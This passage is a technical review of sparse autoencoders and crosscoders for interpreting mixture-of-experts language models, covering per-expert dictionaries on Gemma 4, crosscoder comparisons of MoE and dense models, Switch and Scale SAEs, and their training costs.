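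Goodfire also reports that when it amplified some features too strongly, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. In the non-reasoning models it had worked with, behaviour became more extreme and then incoherent. Goodfire hypothesizes that reasoning training teaches a model to notice when its internal state is confused and to correct course. But R1 is also a mixture of experts, whereas Goodfire's earlier SAE releases include ones for the dense models Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Strong steering might instead send tokens to experts that do not respond to the feature. Repeating the experiment on a dense reasoning model would help separate these explanations.

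In September 2025, Andy Arditi released SAEs with about 131,000 features each for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open MoE models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists them on its *GPT-OSS-20B* page as residual-stream dictionaries for layers including 11 and 23. They use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token can have more active features than a simple one. According to Neuronpedia's *Fall Update*, the site shows each feature's strongest examples from both chat and ordinary text, along with an automatic label. These labels need checking before anyone relies on them. For example, Neuronpedia labels one layer 23 feature "interface" but shows no score for how well that label predicts when the feature is active.

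### How a crosscoder compares two models

The dictionaries above describe one model at a time. To ask whether an MoE model represents different things from a dense model, a researcher needs a common list of features, and a crosscoder provides one. It is a dictionary trained on the activations of two models, A and B, as they read the same text. Each feature has a single activation f_i on a given token but two directions, one for each model:

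x̂^A = Σ_i f_i · d_i^A

x̂^B = Σ_i f_i · d_i^B

For example, if a feature for Polish surnames has activation 3, it contributes 3 times one vector to the reconstruction of model A and 3 times a different vector to that of model B. Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors while allowing only a few active features. If a concept exists only in model A, the crosscoder can lower its error by giving the feature a long vector in A and a very short one in B. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors to decide whether a feature is shared.

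The method favours shared features, because a feature that serves both models reduces two errors while taking only one place among the active features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) demonstrated this on artificial data where it was known which concepts belonged to which model. The crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

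### A dense model and an MoE model with equal active parameters

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, applied this method to two small models that they trained themselves. Both had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token. They trained both on about a billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, code and simple English stories. The MoE model also had a load-balancing loss. They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer of each model, which probably means the residual stream after that layer. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance.

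To classify the features, Chaudhari and colleagues computed

Δ = ½ · ((‖d^dense‖ − ‖d^MoE‖) / max(‖d^dense‖, ‖d^MoE‖) + 1)

This is 0 for a feature with no direction in the dense model, 1 for a feature with no direction in the MoE model, and 0.5 when the two directions are equally long.

| Class | Range of Δ | Features | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-only | 0 to 0.3 | 910 | 4% |
| Shared | 0.3 to 0.7 | 18,940 | 82% |
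| Dense-only | 0.7 to 1 | 3,226 | 14% |

The dense model has about three and a half times as many model-specific features as the MoE model. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that MoE models develop more specialised representations, while dense models spread information over broader features, but their data support this only weakly.

### How reliable are the counts?

A feature counts as "MoE-only" even if its direction in the dense model is half as long as its direction in the MoE model. The label requires Δ to be below 0.3. When the MoE direction is the longer one, Δ is half the ratio of the dense length to the MoE length, so the label covers any feature whose dense direction is less than 60% as long as its MoE direction. Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear separation into three groups, unlike what is usually found for a model and its fine-tuned version, so the number of features in each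 group depends on the thresholds they chose.

Even features with much more lopsided lengths can turn out to be shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with a crosscoder trained on two dense models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They took the 500 features whose lengths were most lopsided toward each model and kept those that had a clear effect when used for steering. They then used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature's direction into the other model, steered both models, and had a language model judge how similar the results were. Many of the supposedly exclusive features produced the same behaviour in both models.

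The lengths also depend on the scale of each model's activations. If the two models shared every concept but the dense model's activations were all twice as long, each dense direction would be twice as long as its MoE counterpart. Δ would then be 0.75, and every feature would count as dense-only. Chaudhari and colleagues do not mention rescaling the activations to a common size, so a difference in scale could explain some of the imbalance between 3,226 and 910.

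Chaudhari and colleagues found that, in their first, standard crosscoder, many features had vectors of similar length in the two models but almost perpendicular directions. They took this as a sign that the method overestimates how much the models share. This concern is sensible when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, since the copy mostly keeps the original's coordinates. It carries less weight for two models trained separately, because a shared concept need not point the same way in both. For example, if someone rotated every activation of a model by 90 degrees in a plane and adjusted its weights to match, the model would compute the same function, but each direction in that plane would be perpendicular to its old version.

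Their remedy is harder to justify for the same reason. They reserved some features as shared and forced each of these to have the same direction in both models, with a smaller sparsity penalty, λ_s, than the other features' λ_f:

L = Σ_m ‖x^m − x̂^m‖² + λ_s · Σ_shared f_i ‖d_i‖ + λ_f · Σ_others f_i (‖d_i^dense‖ + ‖d_i^MoE‖)

Earlier work on fine-tuned models recommended a ratio λ_s/λ_f of 0.1 to 0.2. Here that ratio led to too many active features and poor reconstructions, and Chaudhari and colleagues had to raise it to about 0.7. They suggest that the models' activations differ too much for the usual setting. The formula fits this explanation. At a ratio of 0.1, the penalty on a reserved feature is only a twentieth of the penalty on an ordinary feature with two directions of the same length, so training uses many reserved features, even though a single direction can't fit two unrelated sets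 of coordinates well. At 0.7, the penalty on a reserved feature is about a third of the ordinary one.

In the final crosscoder, the reserved features had matching directions, as the design guarantees. Many of the other features in the shared range had directions that did not match, and some had exactly opposite ones. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never opposite by chance, so the method itself probably produced the opposite pairs. Such a feature may correct a reserved one. Suppose a concept has the direction (2, 0) in the MoE model and (0, 2) in the dense model. A reserved feature can write (1, 1) in both, and a second feature can add (1, −1) in the MoE model and (−1, 1) in the dense model. Together they reproduce both directions exactly, but the concept is counted as two shared features. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

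The claim that the MoE model's features are more specialised conflicts with how often they are active. A specialised feature, such as one for Polish surnames, should be active rarely, but the MoE-only features were active on more tokens than the shared features, and the dense-only features on fewer. The frequent activation may be a side effect of crosscoders, since Chaudhari and colleagues note that in comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned version, each model's exclusive features are active more often than the shared ones.

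If the 910 MoE-only features responded to narrow topics, that would support the claim of specialisation, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what any feature responds to and leave this to future research. They also do not report a comparison of two dense models trained from different random starting points. Each of those models would probably have some features the other lacks, and without knowing how many, we cannot tell how much of the difference between the MoE and dense models comes from the experts.

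Jiralerspong and Bricken interpreted features from a crosscoder that compared gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a dense model. They used middle-layer activations on 100 million matched pairs of tokens. The crosscoder sets aside some features for each model and fixes their directions in the other model at zero. In tests on artificial data, this design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms. In gpt-oss-20b, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and steering with it could switch the refusal on or off. Different companies trained the two models on different data, so the feature probably reflects OpenAI's training choices rather than the MoE architecture.

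### Finding the experts behind a feature

These studies do not identify which experts produce a feature. Deng and colleagues, for example, can make Qwen3-30B-A3B repeat itself, but their work does not show which experts to edit to remove the fault.

The missing information can in principle be recovered with the split that Zhuo and colleagues used for layer-output features, which here has one term for each part of the model that wrote to the residual stream, plus a constant. After the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token has 433 such terms: one for its initial vector, 48 for the attention layers and 384 for the experts, eight in each layer. A layer-output feature in the same model needs only eight. The longer list would also be harder to interpret, because a large term from an early expert may only reflect information that attention had already brought in, and later parts of the model may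 cancel it. None of the residual-stream studies above reports such a split.

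## Does a separate dictionary for each expert reconstruct better than a shared one?

Separate dictionaries reconstructed better in the most direct test so far. Bistras and Johnson trained a small dictionary for each expert at layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B and compared these with three other arrangements that allow the same number of active features. The per-expert dictionaries explained more of the variance in the experts' outputs than the best alternative, by 0.038 as SAEs and 0.060 as transcoders. Part of this lead may come simply from information about which part of the residual stream each expert can write into.

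### One bank of features per expert

Each of the 128 routed experts has its own bank of 512 features, for a total of 65,536. The model's router picks eight experts for each token as usual, and only their banks run. Each bank activates at most four features, so at most 32 of the 4,096 features in those banks are active per token. Gemma's shared expert has no bank.

For a chosen expert j with output u_j, the SAE version computes

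f_j = TopK₄(ReLU(E_j (u_j − ū) + b_j))

û_j = D_j f_j + ū

E_j and D_j are the expert's encoder and decoder matrices. The vector ū is the average expert output in the training data, pooled over all experts, so it gives a bank no information specific to its expert. The transcoder version replaces u_j − ū in the first line with h − h̄, the centred input that all experts at the layer receive.

The training loss divides the weighted squared error by the weighted squared distance from the average:

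L = Σ ‖g_j · (u_j − û_j)‖² / Σ ‖g_j · (u_j − ū)‖²

Both sums run over every token in the batch and every expert chosen for it. Explained variance is 1 minus the same ratio computed on test text. The gating weight g_j is squared, so an error of length 1 adds 0.09 to the numerator for an expert with a weight of 0.3, but only 0.0025 for an expert with a weight of 0.05. Both experts still get four features. A dictionary that could use more of its 32 features for the experts with the largest weights might reconstruct better, but Bistras and Johnson did not try one.

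### The three controls

A per-expert dictionary could reconstruct better for reasons unrelated to the experts, such as storing more features in total or having fewer to choose from for each input. Each control rules out one of these explanations.

The wide rank banks have the same total number of features and parameters as the per-expert dictionary. They sort a token's eight chosen experts by router score and give each rank its own bank, so the output of whichever expert ranks third goes to the third bank. Each bank has 8,192 features, 16 times as many as a per-expert bank, so if the rank banks reconstruct worse than the per-expert dictionary, a smaller dictionary is not the reason.

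The narrow rank banks use the same sorting but have only 512 features each, as many as are available for each token in the per-expert dictionary. If the per-expert dictionary's advantage came only from having few candidate features, the narrow rank banks would have it too.

The random-identity control keeps the per-expert architecture but reshuffles which bank serves which expert for every sequence of text. Expert 76 might use bank 12 in one sequence and bank 90 in the next. Each token still uses eight different banks, and the control removes only the stable link between an expert and a bank.

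| Arrangement | What selects the bank | Banks × features | Features considered per token | SAE explained variance | Transcoder explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-expert | expert's identity | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Wide rank banks | expert's rank | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Narrow rank banks | expert's rank | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Random identity | reshuffled identity | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

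These figures are averages over three random seeds after ten million training tokens, measured on 250,000 tokens of web text. At each of three checkpoints, the worst per-expert run beat the best run of every control, and runs of the same arrangement never differed by more than 0.005. The improvements are modest where the control is strong. The per-expert SAEs leave 48% of the variance unexplained and the wide rank banks leave 52%, so the error falls by about 7%. For the transcoders, the error falls by about 10% relative to the narrow rank banks.

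### Weaknesses of the controls

The wide transcoder scored lower than the narrow one, 0.347 against 0.371, although it could have matched that score by copying the narrow bank's 512 features and keeping its other 7,680 inactive. Each training token appeared only once, so memorisation is an unlikely cause. The wide banks probably needed more training or different settings. Bistras and Johnson used one learning-rate schedule for all four arrangements and acknowledge that tuning the wide banks separately or training them longer might help.

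The wide SAEs showed no sign of catching up with the per-expert SAEs during the run. The gap between them was 0.028 after about two million tokens, 0.037 after five million and 0.038 at the end. However, the learning rate was falling towards a tenth of its peak, which slows progress in every arrangement, so the curves do not show how large the gap would be after a longer run.

Sorting by rank also handicaps a shared dictionary, because an expert that ranks first on one token may rank sixth on the next, so several banks have to learn the same expert's outputs. The experiment did not include a single bank of 65,536 features serving all eight outputs on each token, which would avoid this duplication and is what most people would mean by a shared dictionary. It therefore shows only that 128 banks sorted by expert beat eight banks sorted by rank, not that they beat a single shared dictionary.

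The transcoder controls have a further problem. An SAE can usually identify the expert from the output it reads and reconstructs, but a transcoder reads only h. The third-rank bank must therefore use four active features both to infer from h which expert came third and to predict that expert's output, while a per-expert bank is already assigned to one expert. A fairer control would be a shared transcoder that also receives a learned vector identifying the expert.

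This problem is worst with random identity. All eight banks receive the same h, with no information about which expert each must predict. Suppose two chosen experts with equal gating weights write (2, 0) and (0, 2). The best single prediction for both is (1, 1), which leaves half of their squared length unexplained even with unlimited features. The low score of 0.118 mostly reflects this missing information. Bistras and Johnson caution that this margin measures everything the expert's identity supplies, not just the benefit of sorting features by expert.

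### How far to trust a run of 611 updates

Ten million tokens is a short training run of 611 updates. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder on ten times as many tokens. Each token goes to eight experts, which gives 80 million expert outputs, or an average of 625,000 for each per-expert bank. Routing is uneven, so banks for rarely chosen experts get fewer. A comparison this early shows which arrangement learns fastest, and Bistras and Johnson describe it as evidence of "early sample efficiency".

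They also disclose two problems with their procedure. The six per-expert runs came from an earlier experiment, and they knew those results when they planned the 18 control runs. They had also used the evaluation text when choosing how features activate, so it was not strictly held out. The runs vary so little that reusing the text probably did not create the 0.038 margin. The greater risk is that they chose settings that suited the per-expert dictionary and then applied them to the controls. Retraining all four arrangements, with settings tuned for each, would settle this.

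The study covers one layer, one corpus and one level of sparsity. It does not label the features, so it is unclear whether people can interpret them, and it does not measure how much the model's loss rises when the reconstructions replace the real outputs. The per-expert dictionaries did not train faster than the wide banks.

### The subspace explanation

Each expert in this model can write only to a subspace of at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions. A dictionary reserved for expert 76 has to cover just that subspace, while a shared dictionary has to cover 128 of them. This could explain some or all of the per-expert dictionaries' lead.

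The objection matters little to someone who only wants a good reconstruction. But if the subspace accounts for the whole lead, the result doesn't show whether the router divides text in a way that matches its features. A random division of tokens among experts would produce the same advantage, as long as each expert wrote into its own part of the stream.

The per-expert dictionary has about 291 bits of information per token, about 40 from naming eight experts out of 128 and about 251 from choosing four features out of 512 for each of them. The narrow rank banks have only the 251, and the missing 40 may partly explain why they reconstruct worse. But the wide rank banks, which choose four features out of 8,192 eight times, have about 379 bits and still reconstruct worse than the per-expert dictionary. The amount of information therefore can't by itself explain the lead over the wide banks.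 The information must also be useful, and information about the subspace is one candidate.

Projecting the existing wide rank banks' reconstruction of each expert's output onto that expert's subspace would help measure how much the subspace matters. The projection deletes any part of the reconstruction outside the subspace. The true output has no such part, so the error cannot increase. For example, if the true output is (3, 0), the reconstruction is (2.5, 1) and the expert can write only along the first axis, the squared error falls from 1.25 to 0.25. If projection raised the score from 0.481 to 0.518, the subspace would be enough to explain the SAE result. If the score barely moved, the subspace could still help during training, but it would be a less likely explanation.

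The per-expert banks are also unusual as sparse autoencoders because each has only 512 features, while its expert's output can use up to 704 dimensions. Superposition is the reason to give a dictionary more features than its data has dimensions, but a bank this small could not span the expert's space even with every feature active. The full collection of 65,536 features is 23 times the number of dimensions in the residual stream, but each expert's output is reconstructed from only its own 512. If an expert represents thousands of features in its subspace, its bank can keep only the most common or merge several into one. The experts' outputs may in practice use far fewer than 704 dimensions, in which case 512 features would be plenty, but Bistras and Johnson have not measured this.

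### Do experts write in different directions?

The subspace is a stronger clue if different experts write in different directions. The 128 experts' subspaces cannot all be perpendicular, because a 2,816-dimensional stream has room for only four perpendicular subspaces of 704 dimensions. If the subspaces were oriented at random, a vector in one expert's subspace would on average have a quarter of its squared length inside another's.

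The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) has the most relevant measurements, although it does not cover Gemma 4. For every expert in four MoE models, it takes the 128 directions in which the output matrix writes most strongly. The overlap between experts i and j is

s = (1/128) · ‖Q_iᵀ Q_j‖²

where the columns of Q_i are expert i's 128 directions at right angles to one another, and the norm squares and adds up all the entries of the matrix. This is 1 if the two experts write into the same 128-dimensional space and 0 if their spaces are perpendicular. Random directions would score 128/2,048, or 0.0625, because all four models have a residual stream of 2,048 numbers.

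| Model | Overlap of output directions | Multiple of the random level | Share of the output matrix covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.085 | 1.36 | 39% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.087 | 1.40 | 34% |
| ZAYA1-8B | 0.099 | 1.58 | 23% |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 0.117 | 1.88 | 29% |

The experts' strongest output directions overlap only slightly more than random directions would. This supports the subspace explanation, since knowing which expert produced an output then helps a good deal in predicting its direction. The evidence is limited because the 128 directions account for less than two fifths of each output matrix's squared norm (last column).

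Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *SD-MoE*. They compared experts' weight matrices in Qwen1.5-MoE and a DeepSeek model, and found that the top 1% of directions had a similarity of about 0.7 to 0.8 between experts, compared with only about 0.1 for the remaining directions. Their measure uses only the best-aligned direction in each pair of subspaces, so one shared direction is enough for a high score.

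Both results can be true. Suppose two experts share exactly four of their top 128 directions in a 2,048-dimensional stream, and the other 124 are unrelated. They would score 1, the maximum, on Huang and colleagues' measure but 0.09 on the ZAYA1 measure, close to the values for Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE. Experts therefore plausibly have a few directions in common, while most of each expert's directions are its own. Per-expert banks would have to learn the shared directions 128 times over. One extra bank shared by all experts could learn them once and leave more room in the others, which would be worth testing.

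Weight matrices are an imperfect guide to an expert's outputs, because a few very active neurons can dominate them. On the input side, activations overlap far more than weights do. The ZAYA1 report gives an overlap of 0.092 between the strongest input directions of experts' weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 0.103 in OLMoE. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) measured the vectors the router actually sends to each expert in the same two models, also using 128 directions. Their distances between experts correspond to overlaps of roughly 0.27 to 0.34 on the ZAYA1 scale. If outputs behave the same way, they overlap much more than the weight matrices suggest, and the subspace clue is weaker. Measuring this for Gemma 4 would require only the expert outputs that Bistras and Johnson already feed to their SAEs.

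### Do experts read different inputs?

Tian and colleagues computed expert subspaces from the router's inputs, so their results are not evidence about where experts write. For each expert, they weighted these inputs by the expert's gating weight and found the 128 directions along which the weighted inputs varied most. They then divided the average distance between two experts' subspaces by the distance between one expert's overall subspace and the local subspaces around individual tokens. A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts occupy separate regions. In 18 layers from six models, the ratio ranged from 0.776 to 1.060.

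One of those layers, layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, appears to be the one that Bistras and Johnson used. The ratio there was 0.857, and the subspaces of different experts overlapped by about 0.59, against a random level of 0.045. Tian and colleagues also found that the chosen experts' input subspaces left 13.0% of a token's variation unexplained, while those of a matched set of other experts left 13.2%, the smallest difference of the 18 layers. The comparison covers only the 98 experts that ran often enough, and it subtracts each expert's average input, so it would miss experts that differ mainly in their averages.

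The directions of h are thus poor predictors of which expert a token will go to at this layer. The per-expert transcoder's advantage more likely comes from what each expert does with similar inputs, or from where it writes, than from each bank receiving a narrower range of inputs. Tian and colleagues' other experiments show that experts with overlapping inputs can still do different work. In OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, letting the next-ranked expert contribute improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

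### What routers learn about their experts

Knowing which expert ran might also help because the router groups tokens by something that matters to the expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows why training encourages this. The router scores expert j for a token with vector h as w_j · h, so the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to w_j is a multiple of h. Each row of the expert's two input matrices also multiplies h, so its gradient is another multiple of h. Over training, w_j and these rows therefore add up the vectors of the same tokens, with different coefficients. An expert that does not run on a token gets no such update from it.

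The trained models show signs of this. In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, higher router scores were associated with larger values inside the chosen expert's input step. Ahrac and colleagues then edited the chosen experts' inputs to remove the part of h that lies along the router's row, while keeping the same experts and gating weights. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median of 32 comparable deletions.

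These findings concern the input matrices only. The output matrix sets the subspace, and its gradient works differently. For a chosen expert with neuron values a_j, it is

g_j · (∂L/∂y) a_jᵀ

All eight chosen experts share the same ∂L/∂y, the direction in which changing the layer output would raise the loss. On any one token, training therefore pushes their output columns along the same line, by different amounts. This would tend to make experts that often run together write in similar directions, which would weaken the subspace clue. The coupling that Ahrac and colleagues describe instead supports a rival explanation, that an expert's identity is informative because it indicates something about the content of h.

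A load-balancing loss can weaken this coupling because it sends every token's vector to every router row. Ahrac and colleagues trained two small models with different balancing methods. The average similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The advantage of per-expert dictionaries may therefore vary with a model's training recipe, and testing one layer of Gemma 4 is not enough to tell whether it does.

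*Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) gives weaker evidence that experts do different work on similar inputs. Liu computed each expert's average derivative, the matrix that describes how its output changes when its input changes slightly. Between experts, these matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly zero in Qwen1.5-MoE. This does not settle the subspace question, because two experts that write along the same direction in response to perpendicular inputs would also score zero.

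Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, built an architecture in which the subspace explanation would hold almost by definition. Each of its 768 experts reads the whole input but writes only to its own coordinate of the layer output. The choice of expert therefore fixes the direction of the output, and the contributing experts could be identified even with an SAE on the summed output. The design reduces accuracy. After ten billion training tokens, its loss was 2.417, compared with 2.22 for a standard MoE model that used 3.3% more computation per token. Developers of ordinary MoE models accept overlapping outputs and let experts write in any direction, so a per-expert dictionary has to separate the experts itself.

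### From expert outputs to the layer output

These scores measure reconstruction of each expert's output separately, so they cannot be used to rank per-expert dictionaries against a dictionary on the layer output y. When the experts' outputs partly cancel, per-expert dictionaries can reconstruct each output well but y only moderately well.

Suppose two experts' weighted outputs are (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), and each bank's reconstruction is off by (0.1, 0). Ignoring averages, the errors have a total squared length of 0.02 and the outputs 2.08, so the component score is 99%. But the outputs sum to (0, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.16, and the errors sum to (0.2, 0), with a squared length of 0.04, so the layer-output score is 75%. If the experts' outputs reinforce one another and their errors do not, the layer-output score can be higher than the component score.

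A fair test would add up the eight reconstructions, each multiplied by its gating weight, and measure how closely the total matches y. The baseline would be an SAE trained on y with 65,536 features, 32 of them active at a time. The per-expert dictionaries would need no new training, and the same test would show how much the model's loss rises when each method's reconstruction replaces y.

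## Does reusing the model's routing make dictionaries cheaper to train?

So far, reusing the model's routing has reduced the arithmetic but not the training time. The per-expert dictionaries that Bistras and Johnson trained on Gemma 4 26B-A4B evaluate one sixteenth as many features per token as their wide rank banks, but took 10% to 16% more computing time to train. The per-expert dictionaries reached a given quality after fewer tokens, which may be more useful than the reduction in arithmetic.

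### Why large dictionaries are expensive

Each training step of an SAE has six main computations: running the encoder, running the decoder, and computing gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the feature activations and the constant vector that the SAE subtracts from its input. Without shortcuts, each takes about M·d multiplications per token, for M features and input vectors of d numbers.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, greatly reduced five of the six computations by working only with the active features. Inactive features add nothing to the reconstruction and receive no gradient. With 65,536 features, 32 of them active, and vectors of 2,816 numbers, decoding falls from 185 million multiplications per token to about 90,000. The encoder must still score all 65,536 features to find the 32 largest scores, so total computation cannot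 fall by more than a factor of six. After these changes, Gao and colleagues found that scoring took much of the computation.

The scores (also called pre-activations) also take up much of the memory, since the training code has to hold them until it has found the largest. The biggest dictionary in the study had 16 million features, so the scores for a single token take about 64 megabytes at 32 bits each. Gao and colleagues split the dictionary into 512 parts, and the processors had to exchange their highest scores to find the largest overall.

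Further optimizing the sparse half of the training step saves little. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a decoder that merges decoding with the error calculation. For a dictionary of 65,536 features, this saves about 5% of the time per step and does not reduce peak memory.

Larger dictionaries also need more training text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as M^0.6 for GPT-2 small and M^0.65 for GPT-4. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about one and a half times as many tokens and twice as much compute to score each one, so total compute roughly triples.

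For an MoE model, the compute needed to run the dictionary can approach that needed to run the model itself. Zhuo and colleagues trained a dictionary with about a million features on one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. Scoring every feature takes 2.1 billion multiplications per token. The whole model takes roughly 3.3 billion, about one for each active parameter.

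### Small dictionaries with a learned router

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided most of the scoring by borrowing the MoE design. Their Switch SAE consists of N small SAEs and a router that learns alongside them. For an activation x, it computes

p = softmax(W_router (x − b_router))

x̂ = p_i · E_i(x − b_pre) + b_pre

where i is the small SAE with the highest probability and E_i is its encoder, TopK step and decoder. The other small SAEs do not run. The factor p_i lets the router learn, because the choice of a maximum has no useful gradient, while p_i carries the reconstruction error back to W_router. The training loss also includes the load-balancing penalty that MoE developers use.

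An ordinary SAE uses 2Md parameters per token, and a Switch SAE uses dN + 2Md/N, where the first term is the router. Mudide and colleagues treat the router as negligible and describe savings of up to 128 times, which is slightly too high. With 24,576 features split among 128 small SAEs, the router makes up a quarter of the active parameters, so their own formula gives a saving of 96 times.

The Switch SAE experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a dense model, and about 820 million training tokens. In one comparison, every dictionary used about the same computation per token. The ordinary SAEs had 24,576 features in total, while the Switch SAEs had 24,576 in each of their 2, 4 or 8 parts. The Switch SAEs reconstructed better at every level of sparsity and recovered more of the model's loss. In a separate comparison, Switch SAEs often matched the error of an ordinary TopK SAE with about a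 tenth of the computation.

The result reversed when the SAEs had the same number of features. Switch SAEs with 24,576 features in total were consistently worse than a TopK SAE of the same size, though usually better than older designs. The gap with TopK narrowed as the dictionaries grew.

The learned router reduced quality more on feed-forward outputs, which are the closest equivalent to an MoE layer's output, where MoE researchers would most like to use such a router. With eight small SAEs and 64 active features at layer 8, explained variance fell from 0.989 to 0.987 on the residual stream and from 0.782 to 0.733 on the feed-forward output. Loss recovered on the feed-forward output fell from 0.868 to 0.801.

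### Duplicated features

Mudide and colleagues attribute the loss at fixed width partly to duplicate features. Suppose one small SAE handles code and another handles recipes. Both kinds of text contain numbers, and only one SAE runs on each token, so both SAEs need a feature for numbers. Duplicates are unavoidable unless the features can be divided into groups so that features from different groups never occur on the same token.

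To count the duplicates, Mudide and colleagues looked for pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. An ordinary TopK SAE had almost none. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of the features had a duplicate, and the share was lower when more features could be active at once.

Exact copies probably explain only a small part of the lost quality. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error on GPT-2 small falls roughly as M^−0.26 for a dictionary of M features, so losing a tenth of the features should raise the error by about 3%. At layer 8, the variance that the Switch SAE left unexplained on the residual stream rose from 1.1% to 1.3%, an increase of more than 8% even allowing for rounding. Near-copies could account for some of the rest, because every pair of small SAEs that Mudide and colleagues compared had more similar features than two random blocks from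 an ordinary SAE.

Duplicate features also complicate interpretation. In an automatic detection test, the fixed-width Switch SAEs did better than ordinary SAEs on passages that activated a feature and worse on passages that did not. Mudide and colleagues think this is because Switch SAEs are biased towards frequent, duplicated features, which are easy to recognise but prone to false alarms. A researcher suppressing a concept would also have to find every copy of its feature.

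### Opening several small dictionaries at once

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, reduced the duplication with Scale SAE, which runs at least two small SAEs on each token and keeps the highest-scoring features across all of them. In the example above, a token could then use a code feature from one small SAE and a number feature from another, so fewer concepts would need copies.

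The Scale SAE also amplifies the differences between features. It splits each encoder row into the average row of its small SAE and a remainder, then multiplies the remainder by 1 + ω, where ω is learned in training. In the experiments, ω always converged to a positive value, which moves the rows farther apart.

Xu and colleagues also worked on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They divided 24,576 features among 64, 128 or 256 small SAEs and activated 2, 4 or 8 of them per token, respectively, so each token had 768 candidate features. With 32, 64 and 128 active features per token, the reconstruction error was 37%, 42% and 43% lower than that of the next-best method at the same amount of computation. Overall, they report 24% lower error and 99% fewer duplicated features than earlier routed SAEs.

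The comparison is weaker than it looks from these numbers. To match computation, Xu and colleagues gave the ordinary TopK SAE only 768 features, the same as the number of dimensions in its input vectors. Their Switch SAE also failed to beat this small dictionary, whereas Mudide and colleagues found a clear advantage for Switch SAEs at equal computation. The two studies used different sizes, and Xu and colleagues report unstable training when only one small SAE runs, so the Switch SAE they beat may have been a poor one.

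Opening a second small SAE gave a large gain, but opening more than two added little. With 16 open and very few active features, the error rose sharply, though the scaling step mostly corrected this. Some features were still redundant. For the word "apples" in one sentence, two features in the same small SAE both represented Apple and its iOS software.

### Inheriting the model's router

Bistras and Johnson used the model's own router instead of training a separate one, so their dictionary needs no balancing penalty and its assignment of tokens to banks does not shift during training. Reusing router scores the model has already computed saves very little computation, because a learned router over 128 banks would need only 0.36 million multiplications per token, about 3% of the number needed to score the features in the eight open banks.

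The disadvantage of reusing the model's routing is that training the dictionary cannot change which bank each token goes to. A learned router can send tokens to the banks that reconstruct them best, while the model's router was trained to predict text. Bistras and Johnson suggest comparing the two routers on the same 128 banks but have not done so.

The cosine test that Mudide and colleagues used could miss many of the duplicated features in per-expert banks. Two experts that write into different parts of the residual stream may express the same concept in different directions, so the duplicates would have low cosine similarity. Comparing the passages that activate each feature would be a better test.

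Zhuo and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the duplication. At layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 62% of their features had exactly one expert that supplied at least a fifth of the feature's activation, averaged over a corpus, and 23% had exactly two. If each of these experts needed its own copy of the feature, these features would need about 1.3 copies on average. That may be too low, because it ignores experts with smaller shares and the 14% of features with no such expert. Even so, this duplication is modest compared with scoring 16 times as many features.

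### Fewer multiplications, but no faster

The table compares the per-expert dictionaries with the wide rank banks, which store the same number of features. The memory figures assume that the code holds the scores for a batch of 16,384 tokens at once.

| | Wide rank banks | Per-expert banks |
|---|---|---|
| Features scored per token | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Multiplications for scoring, per token | 185 million | 11.5 million |
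| Multiplications for decoding, per token | 0.09 million | 0.09 million |
| Memory for one batch of scores, at 16 bits | 2.1 GB | 0.13 GB |
| Parameters stored and updated | 369 million | 369 million |
| Training time, SAE | 1 | 1.10 to 1.12 |
| Training time, transcoder | 1 | 1.10 to 1.16 |

The training times are in chip-seconds (the number of processors times the seconds they ran) on accelerators of the same generation, and exclude compilation, evaluation and saving the results. Bistras and Johnson did not report memory use, so the memory saving is also calculated, not measured.

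Two of the paper's suspected causes follow from the table. The optimizer updates all 369 million parameters at every step in both designs. The per-expert design also replaces eight large matrix multiplications with 128 small ones, and accelerators are usually less efficient on small matrices.

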